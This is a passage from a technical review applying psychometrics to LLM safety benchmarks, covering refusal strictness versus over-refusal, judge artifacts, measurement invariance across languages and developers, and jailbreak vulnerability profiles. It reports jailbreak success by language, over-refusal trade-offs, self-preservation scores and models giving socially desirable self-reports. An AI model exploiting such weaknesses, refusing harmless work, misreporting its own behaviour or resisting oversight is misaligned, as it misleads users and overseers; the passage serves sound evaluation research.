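Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Ability on HarmBench correlates at .89 with ability on SORRY-Bench, but both correlate negatively (−.67 to −.77) with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, where a model scores well by answering. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore call the factor "refusal strictness" rather than safety. A developer could raise a model's HarmBench score by making it refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

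Averaging benchmarks such as HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard into one safety score partly cancels what they measure. The abilities on these three have an average correlation of −.18. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that a high score on all three means a strict model, raises the average correlation to .78. The reversed average is a coherent measure of strictness, but a buyer may not want the strictest model.

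Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates strictness from the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If a model refuses a share H of harmful requests and a share F of harmless ones, its discriminability is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and 10 percent of harmless ones has a d′ of 2.56. A model that refuses 98 percent of harmful requests and 31 percent of harmless ones has almost the same d′, 2.55. On a test made only of harmful requests, the second model fails a fifth as often as the first, yet it is no better at recognising harm and merely refuses more readily.

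*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies this theory to system prompts, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. It reports that these instructions changed the models' readiness to refuse more than their ability to tell the two kinds of request apart.

The trade-off is far from complete. A correlation of −.77 leaves 41 percent of the variance in OR-Bench-Hard unexplained, and one of −.67 leaves 55 percent, so equally strict models may still differ in how well they recognise harm. But neither MultiJail nor HarmBench is designed to measure refusals of harmless requests, so a general factor found in either could be a general reluctance to answer. XSTest, which matches safe and unsafe prompts by structure, could separate this reluctance from the ability to recognise harm. It is part of *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026),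 an audit covering more than 7.1 million prompt–response pairs.

### Groups that match the judges

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues based the factor names on the benchmarks' content and say the names need more validation. Content doesn't explain two of the groupings well. Do-Not-Answer shares a factor with TruthfulQA, even though it consists of harmful requests. AdvBench also consists of plain harmful requests, but it shares a factor with Health-ORSC rather than with HarmBench.

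The eight benchmarks group by type of judge exactly as they group by factor. All four benchmarks on the refusal factor use a language model as the judge, both on the contextual factor use string matching, and both on the truthfulness factor use smaller trained scoring models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not discuss this pattern. There are 210 ways to divide eight benchmarks into one group of four and two pairs, so a random division would match the judges exactly about 0.5 percent of the time. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because it depends on deciding after the fact that a classifier and a similarity score are the same type of judge.

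String matching could produce a factor. This kind of judge looks for stock phrases of refusal, such as an apology. A model that answers "No spoilers from me!" has kept the secret, but if the phrase isn't on the list, the judge counts a failure. The model will then look unsafe on every benchmark scored this way, whatever the subject. The 192 models collected by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues include Llama Guard 4, which labels text as safe or unsafe instead of conversing. Its labels contain neither harmful content nor an apology, so a string matcher would probably count them as failures, while a language model judge would probably count them as safe.

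Keyword matching and language-model judges can disagree widely about how often attacks succeed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. For attacks that used less common languages, the success rate was 96.0 percent by keyword matching but 2.7 percent by a language model's judgment. Presumably the replies seldom contained the refusal phrases that keyword matching checks for. Keyword matching works worst on foreign languages, so the gap is probably smaller for English prompts.

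Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured the effects of prompts and scoring separately. They gave the prompts from five safety benchmarks to thirteen open models and scored every response with all five benchmarks' scoring methods (the judge together with its instructions and scale). A model's unsafe rate typically varied with a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points when only the scoring method changed, and 9.9 points when only the prompts changed. In one case, a benchmark's own judge marked 97 percent of responses unsafe, while another benchmark's judge marked about 12 percent of the responses to the same prompts unsafe.

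These numbers show that the choice of judge matters, but not that it creates factors. A judge that is equally harsh on every model shifts all the rates without changing any correlation. Changes in the models' ranking are better evidence, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell found many among mid-ranked models. One model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the thirteen places as prompts and scoring methods changed, while Gemma-2-9B-IT always stayed among the three safest.

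They also used a multitrait-multimethod analysis, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959. It compares correlations between measures of the same trait by different methods with correlations between measures of different traits by the same method. Here the traits are harm categories and the methods are whole benchmarks, including both prompts and scoring. If scores mainly reflect the harm category, correlations for the same category across benchmarks should be higher than correlations between different categories within a benchmark.

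| Harm category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | .84 | .81 |
| Adult content | .85 | .84 |
| Malware | .78 | .81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | .39 | .72 |
| Political campaigning | .37 | .76 |
| Privacy | .29 | .69 |

For fraud, adult content and malware, all the correlations are near .8, which is roughly what a strong general factor would produce. For the other three categories, a model's rank depends more on the benchmark than on the subject. A factor analysis of privacy scores from these benchmarks might well find factors that correspond to benchmarks. With only thirteen models, however, the correlations are imprecise. A correlation of .29, for example, has a confidence interval from −.31 to .73. Three of the thirteen were also versions modified to remove refusals, which probably raises every correlation.

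Judge type is a more convincing explanation for the string-matching pair than for Do-Not-Answer and TruthfulQA. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated their tests, the scored result changed for a median of 2.8 percent of prompts on Do-Not-Answer and 25 percent on TruthfulQA. Two judges that behave so differently are less likely to make the same mistakes. Something other than scoring may connect the two benchmarks, perhaps the knowledge that both require. The refusal and contextual factors also correlate at .65 across judge types, so at least some of what they share does not depend on the type of judge.

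Fonseca Rivera and colleagues provide the models' responses, so all eight benchmarks could be rescored with one judge without querying the models again. If AdvBench then loaded on the same factor as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, the third factor would turn out to be mostly a product of string matching.

### More than one factor within HarmBench

Judge type can't explain the results of Stewart and colleagues, because the same two language models scored every response in their data. The data come from HELM Safety, a public set of safety results from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Stewart and colleagues considered four datasets of harmful requests, but on three, models passed 92 to 94 percent of the time, which left little to analyse. On the fourth, HarmBench, the pass rate was 67 percent, even though a response passed only if both judges gave it a perfect score.

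HarmBench contains 199 standard requests (put directly), 99 contextual requests (embedded in a longer scenario) and 100 copyright requests (asking the model to reproduce protected text). It also sorts these requests into seven harm domains. Stewart and colleagues withheld a random fifth of the responses and compared how well different factor structures predicted them.

| Factor structure | Log-loss on hidden responses |
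|---|---|
| One factor, prompts may differ in discrimination | .470 |
| One factor, equal discrimination | .330 |
| One factor, with a floor on the chance of a safe response | .322 |
| Two to ten factors without assigned prompts | .282 to .287 |
| Three factors by request type, equal discrimination | .263 |
| Three factors by request type | .258 |
| Seven factors by harm domain | .255 |

A constant prediction of 67 percent would score about .63. The best one-factor version scores .322, which is 83 percent of the improvement over that baseline that three factors achieve. Some of this improvement comes from knowing which prompts are difficult, not from differences between models. Still, one factor already predicts fairly well, and the extra factors refine its prediction.

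The .470 is probably an estimation failure. The version that produced it includes the equal-discrimination version as a special case, so it should fit the data used for estimation at least as well. But after the complexity penalty is removed from the published AIC values, its misfit is 24,052, compared with 16,200 for the special case. The structure with three unassigned factors has a milder form of the same problem, with a misfit of 12,520 compared with 11,629 for its special case, the three factors by request type. The cleanest comparison is therefore between the simplest versions, where going from one factor to three lowers the log-loss from .330 to .263.

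Copyright is responsible for much of that improvement. Standard and contextual abilities correlate at .785, but copyright correlates with them at only .451 and .603. Among the seven domains, copyright's correlations with the others range from .34 to .64, while the rest mostly correlate at between .65 and .85. Stewart and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can reproduce protected text only if it has memorised it. A model that hasn't memorised a song's lyrics passes without refusing, much as a model that can't interpret a harmful request in Javanese doesn't comply with it.

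They therefore repeated the analysis without the copyright requests. One factor scored .293, and separate factors for standard and contextual requests scored .278 (lower is better). Two factors did better in all five random divisions of the data, so the difference is unlikely to be an accident of the division. But the improvement is small. The second factor raises the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual outcomes from 74.6 to 75.7 percent. With copyright requests included, going from the best single factor to three had raised it from 72.5 to 77.3 percent.

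The near tie between three factors by request type and seven by harm domain doesn't show whether framing or subject matters more, because both structures benefit from giving copyright its own factor. Comparing standard with contextual requests doesn't isolate the effect of framing either, because the two sets in HarmBench ask for different things. The contextual requests might be harder for a model to handle because of the surrounding scenario or because of what they ask for.

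### Reconciling the three results

Much of the disagreement between Zhang and colleagues and Stewart and colleagues comes from their different criteria for counting dimensions. If two large, equal groups of prompts have factors that correlate at .785, the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second is (1 + .785)/(1 − .785) = 8.3. Under the rule Zhang and colleagues used, these prompts would count as one-dimensional, even more clearly than MultiJail. Testing on hidden responses is more sensitive and can detect the second factor. Zhang and colleagues' finding of one dimension and Stewart and colleagues' finding of two are therefore both compatible with an underlying correlation of about .8.

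The criterion does not explain why Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three factors. One factor accounts for 47 percent of the variance and a second adds 22 points, so the ratio is roughly 2.1, which fails the eigenvalue rule too. The prompts and judges are likelier reasons. MultiJail asks many kinds of harmful questions in the same plain way, whereas the eight benchmarks also test truthfulness and unnecessary refusals. A single judge's biases can strengthen a general factor, which is a risk for Zhang and colleagues, while using different judges can split one, which is a risk for Fonseca Rivera and colleagues.

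The studies also tested different models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested models with between a billion and about a trillion parameters. Zhang and colleagues tested sixteen models, all from five large developers. Of the 81 models in Stewart and colleagues' study, 21 came from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. The average pass rate was 78 percent for closed models and 51 percent for open ones. Any trait that separates well-funded developers from the others will look general in such a sample. It is therefore unclear in which direction a different sample would shift the results.

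By the cutoffs proposed earlier, a correlation between .3 and .9 indicates a mixture of general and separate traits. The correlation is .785 between standard and contextual requests (95 percent confidence interval about .68 to .86) and .65 between refusal strictness and contextual harm (about .54 to .74). Both intervals lie within that range. The true intervals are wider because these calculations treat related models as independent and ignore error in estimating the factors.

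### Factor studies of other safety behaviour

Several other studies from 2026 looked for general factors in safety, mostly in behaviour other than refusing harmful requests. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) found the strongest factor. It tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as honesty, manipulation, resistance to jailbreaks and acceptance of human control. The largest component explained 60.2 percent of the variance and the next 7.8 percent. Parallel analysis kept only the largest component.

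One model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged all the scenarios. Its scores correlated at .84 with human ratings on a sample of fifty, which supports its overall accuracy but doesn't rule out a consistent bias about particular models. The factor also correlated at .72 with an index of general capability among the 19 models that had an index score. More capable models may simply be better at identifying what a scenario calls for. None of the three refusal studies tested whether its general factor also correlates with capability.

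Self-preservation was the only one of the 37 behaviours in Petrova and Burden's study with a negative loading on the general factor (−.11). With 24 models, a value so close to zero is better read as no clear relationship, though they suggest that self-preservation may even be opposed to general alignment.

Two studies of AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, found much less agreement between tests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared the rankings of twelve models on four benchmarks and found a Kendall's W, a measure of agreement, of .10. Chance alone gives an average of .25 with four rankings. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on two of the benchmarks and the safest on a third. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), which covers 18 models, the largest component explained 48.7 percent of the variance, but it combined some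 safety scores with general capability. When the analysis used ranks instead, parallel analysis kept no factors. The safety of agents may be less general than refusal in conversation, but agent benchmarks also test different things. One may measure whether an agent agrees to a harmful task, and another whether hidden instructions in a document can mislead it.

Other researchers have altered the models themselves. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) analyses 73 to 89 variants of each of three base models, which the researchers had prompted or trained to show particular traits. The same three factors appeared in all three sets of variants. Their loadings had a similarity of at least .92, where 1 is identical, compared with .58 at the upper end for random data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that when fine-tuning made models misbehave, most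 of the variation across eight kinds of misbehaviour lay along one shared dimension. These results show how traits change together within a model, and models from different developers may not differ in the same way. But the three refusal studies lack a check like the replication across base models. Researchers could add one by fitting each study's factors separately to open and closed models.

### A broad refusal factor with narrower ones beneath it

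The three studies of refusal fit reasonably well with a higher-order model, with a broad tendency to refuse above several narrower ones. Since the correlation between two narrow factors is the product of their loadings on the broad one, the three correlations from HarmBench determine the squared loadings:

- standard requests: .785 × .451/.603 = .59
- contextual requests: .785 × .603/.451 = 1.05
- copyright requests: .451 × .603/.785 = .35

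A squared loading can't exceed 1, but 1.05 is close enough for estimation error to explain. On this reading, the broad factor is almost identical to the ability to refuse contextual requests. It accounts for about 59 percent of the differences between models in standard ability and 35 percent in copyright ability. Three correlations are too few to test the higher-order model, because estimating the three loadings uses all of them.

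In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, a broad factor could account for the correlation of .65 between refusal strictness and contextual harm. If both depend on it equally, each would have a loading of .81. The loadings would be higher if string matching has made the two look more separate than they are. Truthfulness would not belong under this factor, since it is nearly uncorrelated with refusal strictness. Do-Not-Answer is a problem for this explanation, because it consists of harmful requests and should belong under the broad factor. Rescoring it with a language model would be especially informative.

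Most of this evidence comes from requests that are direct, translated or placed in a scenario. AHB adds changes of style, and it groups with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which suggests that the broad factor covers some rewording. The factor may not cover deliberately optimised attacks. When Atil and colleagues compared six models, the safety ranking on plain requests did not carry over to an optimised prompt. Six models are too few to show that safety on plain requests is unrelated to safety under optimised attacks, and the larger studies can't settle the question because they hardly tested such attacks.

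## Checking that a safety score means the same across framings, languages and developers

Even if one factor explains how models differ in English, the same prompts in Portuguese might measure something else. Suppose a model keeps 80 percent of the secrets that users ask for in English and 60 percent in Portuguese. It may be less careful in Portuguese, or the translator may have turned a blunt request for the murderer's name into an innocent-sounding question about the last chapter. The model would answer that question more often even if it were equally careful in both languages.

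A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing on the same scale in every group or condition. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a definition that William Meredith gave in 1993:

P(response | ability, group) = P(response | ability)

Once testers know a model's safety ability, also knowing the group shouldn't help them predict the model's response to a prompt. The groups can be developers, whose different models answer the same prompts. They can also be languages or framings, where the same models answer different versions of each prompt.

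### What has to stay the same

Psychologists usually check invariance in steps. They use a factor model in which a score equals an intercept, plus a loading times the ability, plus noise. The intercept is the score expected at average ability.

| Level | What must be equal | What testers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which scores load on which factors | The pattern of factors, but not the scores |
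| Metric | Loadings as well | Correlations and other relationships between abilities |
| Scalar | Intercepts as well | Average ability |

If stories and sports form two factors in English but only one in Portuguese, even configural invariance fails. Scores from the two languages then can't be compared at all, according to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, because they may summarise different things. Equal loadings mean that an extra unit of ability has the same effect in both languages. As *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* points out, the two scales may still start from different points, so comparing averages also requires equal intercepts.

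Testing whether jailbreak susceptibility is a general trait does not require full invariance. If Portuguese makes every prompt harder by the same amount, the correlation between models' standings in English and Portuguese does not change. Equal intercepts matter when testers compare levels, for example when a developer wants to use a model's English results to justify releasing it in Brazil.

### How a framing can change a prompt

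In item response theory, discrimination plays the part of the loading and difficulty that of the intercept. Take again a prompt with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, to which a model with a safety ability of 1 gives a safe response with probability .73. If putting the request as fiction raises the difficulty to 1, that probability falls to .50. The table adds a weaker model and a different kind of change:

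| Prompt | Model with ability 1 | Model with ability −1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | .73 | .27 | .46 |
| Difficulty rises from 0 to 1 | .50 | .12 | .38 |
| Discrimination falls from 1 to 0.25 | .56 | .44 | .12 |

If fiction raises the difficulty of every prompt by 1, all the models fail more often but keep their order.

If fiction makes only some of the prompts harder, those prompts show differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that their difficulty differs between the two conditions for models of equal ability. If this happens to four prompts out of ten, the model with an ability of 1 drops from 73 percent safe responses to 64 percent on the whole test. It would drop to 50 percent on the four affected prompts alone and stay at 73 percent on the other six, so the apparent effect of fiction depends on which requests the testers chose. DIF between developers can also distort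 rankings. If the four prompts are harder only for one developer's models, its model with an ability of 1 will score 64 percent, while an equally able model from another developer will score 73 percent.

A loss of discrimination weakens the case for a general trait more. In the last row of the table, the gap between two models shrinks from 46 points to 12, so responses under the new framing carry much less information about the ability that the direct requests measured. This could happen if the weakest models look safe only because they don't understand the requests.

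DIF can reflect a real difference between models rather than a faulty prompt. For example, the four harder prompts might all concern weapons, and one developer's models might be worse at refusing those. A statistical test can show that something besides the single ability affects the responses, but somebody has to read the prompts to find out what.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested the effect of wording by giving every model identical pre-written versions of the same harmful requests in five forms. On average, one form revealed only about 53 percent of the unsafe behaviour that all five revealed together, and reaching 85 percent took about three forms. These averages don't show whether different forms elicited unsafe behaviour on different requests, which would be DIF, or whether one form was more effective than the rest across all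 requests.

### Choosing anchor items

Testers can identify prompts whose difficulty shifted only by comparing them with prompts whose difficulty didn't. Suppose ten prompts all have a difficulty of 0 in English. In Portuguese, models respond to the first five as before but fail more often on the other five, as if the difficulty of those five had risen to 1. Perhaps Portuguese makes no general difference, and the other five translations came out harder by 1. Or perhaps Portuguese makes every prompt harder by 1, and the first five translations came out easier by 1. Both explanations predict the same responses, so no amount of data can show which is right.

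Testers can work out which prompts shifted by assuming that others, called anchor items, stayed the same. If they assume that the first five prompts mean the same in both languages, the other five must have shifted. But testers must know which prompts are stable before they can find the unstable ones. *Using restricted factor analysis to select anchor items* distinguishes strategies that rely on prior knowledge or expert advice from those that pick anchors from the responses themselves. Fluent speakers could vouch for some translations, but they can't know whether a model's safety training covers both versions equally well.

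Methods that use the responses make the assumption in a different way. A common one tests each prompt against all the others and keeps those that seem to shift least. *Anchor Point Selection* explains that this assumes shifts in the two directions cancel out, and that false alarms become much more common when they don't. Another method, purification, removes suspicious prompts from the anchor set and repeats the analysis. According to *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items*, it implicitly assumes that a reasonably large set of stable prompts exists.

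Zhang and colleagues found no usable anchors through purification in their study of ten languages, so they used a simpler rule. They dropped prompts with safe rates below 5 or above 95 percent. For each remaining prompt, they compared English with each of the nine other languages using Lord's χ², which measures how much a prompt's difficulty and discrimination differ between two languages. They chose the 40 prompts with the lowest average χ² as anchors. The statistical model then kept the anchors' shifts close to zero without forcing them to zero.

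By a second method of detecting DIF, which doesn't need a common scale, the anchors were more stable than the candidates that Zhang and colleagues had rejected, but far from perfectly stable. The method flagged the anchors for changes in discrimination in an average of 3.0 of the nine languages, compared with 5.6 for the rejected candidates.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their rule on simulated responses, where they knew which prompts had shifted. The simulations had as many configurations, prompts and languages as the real data. This table gives the percentage of the 40 chosen anchors that had in fact shifted:

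| Share of prompts that shifted | Equal numbers harder and easier | 59% harder, 41% easier | All harder | Choosing at random (all harder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 10.1 |
| 25% | 0.9 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 24.3 |
| 40% | 2.4 | 17.3 | 33.8 | 39.8 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 27.0 | 60.4 | 50.2 |

When half of the prompts became harder and none became easier, about 24 of the rule's 40 anchors were bad, which is worse than choosing at random. The ten-prompt example has the same pattern, and the shifted half there looks just as stable as the other half. Translation could plausibly produce this pattern, because a language with little safety training might make many prompts harder and few easier.

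Zhang and colleagues calculated the 59/41 split using the anchors they had already chosen, so bad anchors would have distorted it too. They acknowledge this and call the split's match with the real data a check of self-consistency rather than independent validation.

### Language gaps for particular prompts

With the anchors in place, Zhang and colleagues extended the usual formula to

P(safe) = σ(a[(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)])

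Here δ is the change in a model's ability in a language, γ is the extra difficulty of the language for all prompts, and τ is the extra difficulty of one prompt in that language. All three are zero in English. A prompt with a large τ shows DIF.

Of the 275 non-anchor prompts, 44 percent in Javanese and 34 percent in Swahili had a positive τ larger than the language's overall shift. In the other seven languages, the figure was between 17 and 27 percent. With τ included, the formula ranked hidden safe responses above hidden unsafe ones 94 percent of the time, up from 89 percent without it. Including τ didn't help when a whole language was hidden, because a prompt's gap in Swahili, for example, can't be estimated without Swahili responses.

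The size of the gaps depends on the reference language. Zhang and colleagues used each of the other nine languages as the reference in turn and listed the hundred largest gaps each time. On average, two lists shared the equivalent of about 55 entries, compared with the three or four expected by chance. The gaps are real, but which prompts rank as the worst depends partly on the reference language.

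Poor translation explains some of the most extreme cases. The mistranslated prompt about hot-wiring a car accounts for seven of the fifteen largest gaps, and only 43 percent of responses to its Bengali version counted as safe. But translation quality explains only about 1 percent of the variance in τ across all prompts.

Native speakers also looked at thirty prompts that had extreme gaps despite perfect translations. In twelve, they identified a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to the FBI or American Social Security numbers. These mismatches are only a possible explanation for the gaps, because the sample was small and the speakers knew they were looking for mismatches.

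A more basic limitation is that the formula gives the discrimination a the same value in every language, so Zhang and colleagues assumed the equivalent of equal loadings instead of testing it. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) give reason to doubt that assumption in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* They tested about a hundred models with fewer than 20 billion parameters on translated benchmarks of ability, not safety, and estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination separately in each language.

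On a set of school mathematics problems in eleven languages, rankings of the questions by difficulty agreed fairly well across languages (Kendall's W = .53). Rankings by discrimination agreed much less (W = .19, where chance would give .09). Noise is unlikely to explain all of this disagreement, since estimates from two halves of the models agreed well within each language.

Difficulty wasn't very stable either. Dhar and colleagues found significant DIF relative to English in 48 percent of the mathematics problems they tested and 32 percent of the questions from a general knowledge benchmark. Among the flagged questions, the average shift in difficulty changed the chance of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points. These percentages also depend on anchors, here the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranks varied least between languages. They couldn't identify a stable set of anchors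 for discrimination, so they didn't test individual questions for changes in it.

Unstable discrimination makes it harder to build a short multilingual test. Dhar and colleagues picked the most informative half of the general knowledge questions in one language and used them to rank models in another. When they judged informativeness by difficulty alone, the ranking correlated at .88 with the full-test ranking in the second language. When they also used discrimination, the correlation fell to .78. A red team that selects its most discriminating prompts in English and then translates them may have the same problem, although nobody has shown that refusals behave like answers to general knowledge questions.

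### Models that are least safe in English

Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of their 61 configurations failed most often in English, although earlier research had led them to expect more failures in languages with little training data. The 22 were all 16 Grok, all 4 DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 Claude configurations. The count stayed between 19 and 22 when they changed the reference language. The pattern also appears in the raw failure rates, so it doesn't depend on the choice of anchors.

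Grok's configurations failed much more often in English (22.0 percent of attempts) than in Bengali (12.3 percent). Zhang and colleagues read 300 pairs of responses from the configurations that were weakest in English and found detailed compliance in English alongside short refusals in the other language. Given this and the earlier check for incomprehension, the most likely explanation is that the configurations really do behave differently across languages.

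The evidence for other families is weaker. Counting one configuration per model, six of the sixteen models were least safe in English, including all four Grok models. If language made no difference, a model tested in ten languages would still fail most often in English about one time in ten, so the two among the other twelve models are close to what chance would produce. DeepSeek's overall failure rate was only about 3 percent, which leaves little room for differences between languages.

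On the second dataset, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the reversal isn't an accident of one set of prompts. But eight Grok configurations that showed the reversal on the first dataset didn't show it on XSafety, and eight GPT configurations showed it only on XSafety. XSafety shares only four of its ten languages with the first dataset, and whether a configuration is least safe in English depends on which other languages are tested. The replication supports the claim that English isn't always the safest language, but not that the reversal is a fixed feature of particular models.

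Other studies found, as expected, that attacks succeed more often outside English. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), attacks on ten frontier models succeeded 34.5 percent of the time in English and between 38.7 and 48.3 percent in Spanish, German, French, Japanese and Indonesian. General command of the language didn't explain the difference. Models that scored higher on a knowledge test were safer overall, but the correlation between knowledge and safety fell to −.03 once the researchers subtracted each model's and each language's average.

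*AfriGuard* (2026) reports that models refused unsafe prompts more often in English translation than in most African languages. Its results varied with the system used to detect refusals, so the detector may account for part of that gap. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) estimated how translating components of a prompt affected refusal. The estimated effects ranged from 0.5 to 13.7 percentage points for Spanish across four models, and from −0.5 to 5.3 for Chinese.

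Applying the same correction for a language to every model would therefore be a mistake. For example, adding ten points to each model's English failure rate to estimate its Bengali rate would give the wrong size of difference for some models and the wrong direction for Grok, which fails less often in Bengali than in English.

### OpenAI and Anthropic models on HarmBench

A benchmark may not measure safety the same way across developers if its prompts show differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that models of similar ability have different odds of passing a prompt depending on who developed them. Stewart and colleagues tested for this by comparing 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench. Using the Mantel–Haenszel method, they sorted the models into three bands of estimated ability and compared the odds that each developer's models would pass a given prompt within each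 band. To decide which differences were too large to be chance, they simulated 5,000 datasets without DIF and recorded the largest difference in each. They flagged a prompt only if its difference exceeded 95 percent of those maximums.

Differential item functioning (DIF) is separate from average safety. Closed models passed far more often than open ones, but no prompt was flagged for DIF, because closed and open models of similar ability responded similarly. OpenAI and Anthropic models had close average pass rates (87 and 89 percent), but 13 of the 398 prompts were flagged when the two were compared.

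Stewart and colleagues then estimated ability separately for standard, contextual and copyright requests and matched models within each type, which left only one flag. A second method, which didn't sort models into bands, gave 17 flags before this matching and two after it. When they matched models within harm domains instead, most domains had no flags, but cybercrime still had two under the first method and four under the second.

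According to Stewart and colleagues, the 13 flags could still reflect a real difference between the developers' models rather than an artifact of the single score. They estimate ability within a type from the same prompts they are testing, so the estimates can absorb a real difference. Suppose every model from one developer is weak at keeping sports secrets. If testers match models on overall ability, these models fail the sports prompts unusually often, and testers flag those prompts. If testers match on sports ability, they compare each of these models with an equally weak model from the other developer, and the flags disappear even though the first developer's models are still worse at keeping sports secrets.

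The drop from 13 flagged prompts to 1 under the strict threshold also makes the change look more complete than it was. Under a looser threshold, which each prompt has a 5 percent chance of exceeding by luck, the single score flagged 94 prompts and matching within request type flagged 50. Chance alone would give about 20. Some of the other 30 may reflect real differences, but others may be flagged only because models from the same developer resemble one another.

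The small number of models from each developer adds to the uncertainty. Even without the bands and the strict threshold, if half of the 21 OpenAI models passed a prompt, about 86 percent of the 11 Anthropic models would have to pass it for the difference to be significant at the usual level. Smaller differences could easily go unnoticed.

### Personality questionnaires given to models

The largest failures of invariance occur when researchers give models questionnaires written for people. One item in a standard personality questionnaire describes someone who is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. Among people, the item loads at .60 on open-mindedness, so open-mindedness explains 36 percent of the variance in their answers. When Sühr and colleagues gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 a hundred times, the loading was .25, and open-mindedness explained about 6 percent. GPT-4 also gave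 the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 items.

This experiment treats repeated answers from one model as if they came from a population, which Sühr and colleagues admit is open to dispute. Comparisons between models also fail to recover the structure found in people. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports that when 50 models answered 45 questionnaires designed to measure many different traits, one component accounted for 47 percent of the variance between models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reviews factor analyses in which the human personality structure fitted models' answers poorly.

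*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects that human data often fail these tests too, especially across populations, so a model's failure shows little about how well it imitates people. That is a fair point about imitation, but it doesn't help with interpreting a model's score, since comparing scores across human populations is also unreliable when invariance fails.

Sühr and colleagues extend the warning to tests written for models. Developers fine-tune their models to different degrees and on different data, so a benchmark may measure different things even in two language models. A developer could raise its model's HarmBench score by training on similar prompts, without improving the model's refusals elsewhere.

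A questionnaire written for models can have a stable structure and still fail to predict behaviour. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models thirty times. The answers formed five factors, all with reliabilities of at least .93, and Contreras found the same factors after splitting the data in half. People then rated samples of the models' ordinary responses on the same five traits. On average, the models' self-reports correlated with these ratings at only .09.

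The trait closest to jailbreak resistance is guardedness, the tendency to be cautious and refuse ambiguous requests. Models' self-reported guardedness correlated at −.14 with the human ratings (95 percent confidence interval −.49 to .16). The ratings were consistent enough to allow a correlation of nearly .8, so unreliable ratings can't explain this result. Claude Opus 4.6's answers put it two standard deviations below the average for guardedness, while people rated it slightly above average. Agree-or-disagree statements and multiple-choice scenarios about the same behaviours also ranked the models in unrelated orders.

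*The Personality Illusion* (2025) found a similar gap for human personality traits. Self-reports agreed only modestly with behaviour, even for some of the largest models. One possible reason, according to *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), is that it is obvious what questionnaire items measure, so models can give the socially desirable answer. If a model says it would never reveal the murderer's name, that is therefore poor evidence that it won't.

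Checking a model's self-reports against another model's ratings can hide a mismatch between the self-reports and human ratings. Contreras found that self-reports of responsiveness, meaning how much a model adapts to the user and engages with the request, correlated at .53 with model judges' ratings but at only .18 with ratings by people who had read the same kind of responses.

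## Which prompts break which model

Two models can each give away 20 percent of the secrets that users ask for and still have few failures in common. One might reveal a murderer's identity in a comic sketch, and the other a football score in Portuguese. A vulnerability profile shows which prompts each model fails on, much as the if–then patterns in Mischel and Shoda's camp study showed which situations set off each child. Unlike psychologists, who can't raise the same child twice, researchers can train the same model twice to find out where its pattern comes from.

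*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 models in this way. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict huge amounts of text, then post-train it to answer as an assistant and refuse harmful requests. Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of pretrained models that covers 25 data recipes (ways of choosing and filtering the text), with three pretraining runs for each. The three runs use the same text and differ only in their seed, which sets the model's random starting values and the order of the text. Chang and colleagues gave all 75 models the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples. Each model has a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

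Every model responded to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, for a total of nearly ten million responses. A classifier called WildGuard labelled each response as a refusal or non-refusal. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its 20 responses labelled as non-refusals.

### Comparing two profiles

Twenty responses give only a rough failure rate, so even two identical copies of a model would have profiles that correlate below 1. To correct for this noise, Chang and colleagues compared each model's odd-numbered responses with its even-numbered ones and used the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of all 20. They then divided each correlation between two models by the square root of the product of their reliabilities.

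For the data recipe studied most closely, the reliabilities were about .945. The observed correlation was .930 between two models from the same pretraining run and .767 between two models from different runs. Correcting for unreliability raises these to .930/.945 = .984 and .81. The table gives corrected correlations and other comparisons for all 25 recipes.

| Comparison of two models | Same pretraining run | Same recipe, different run | Different recipes |
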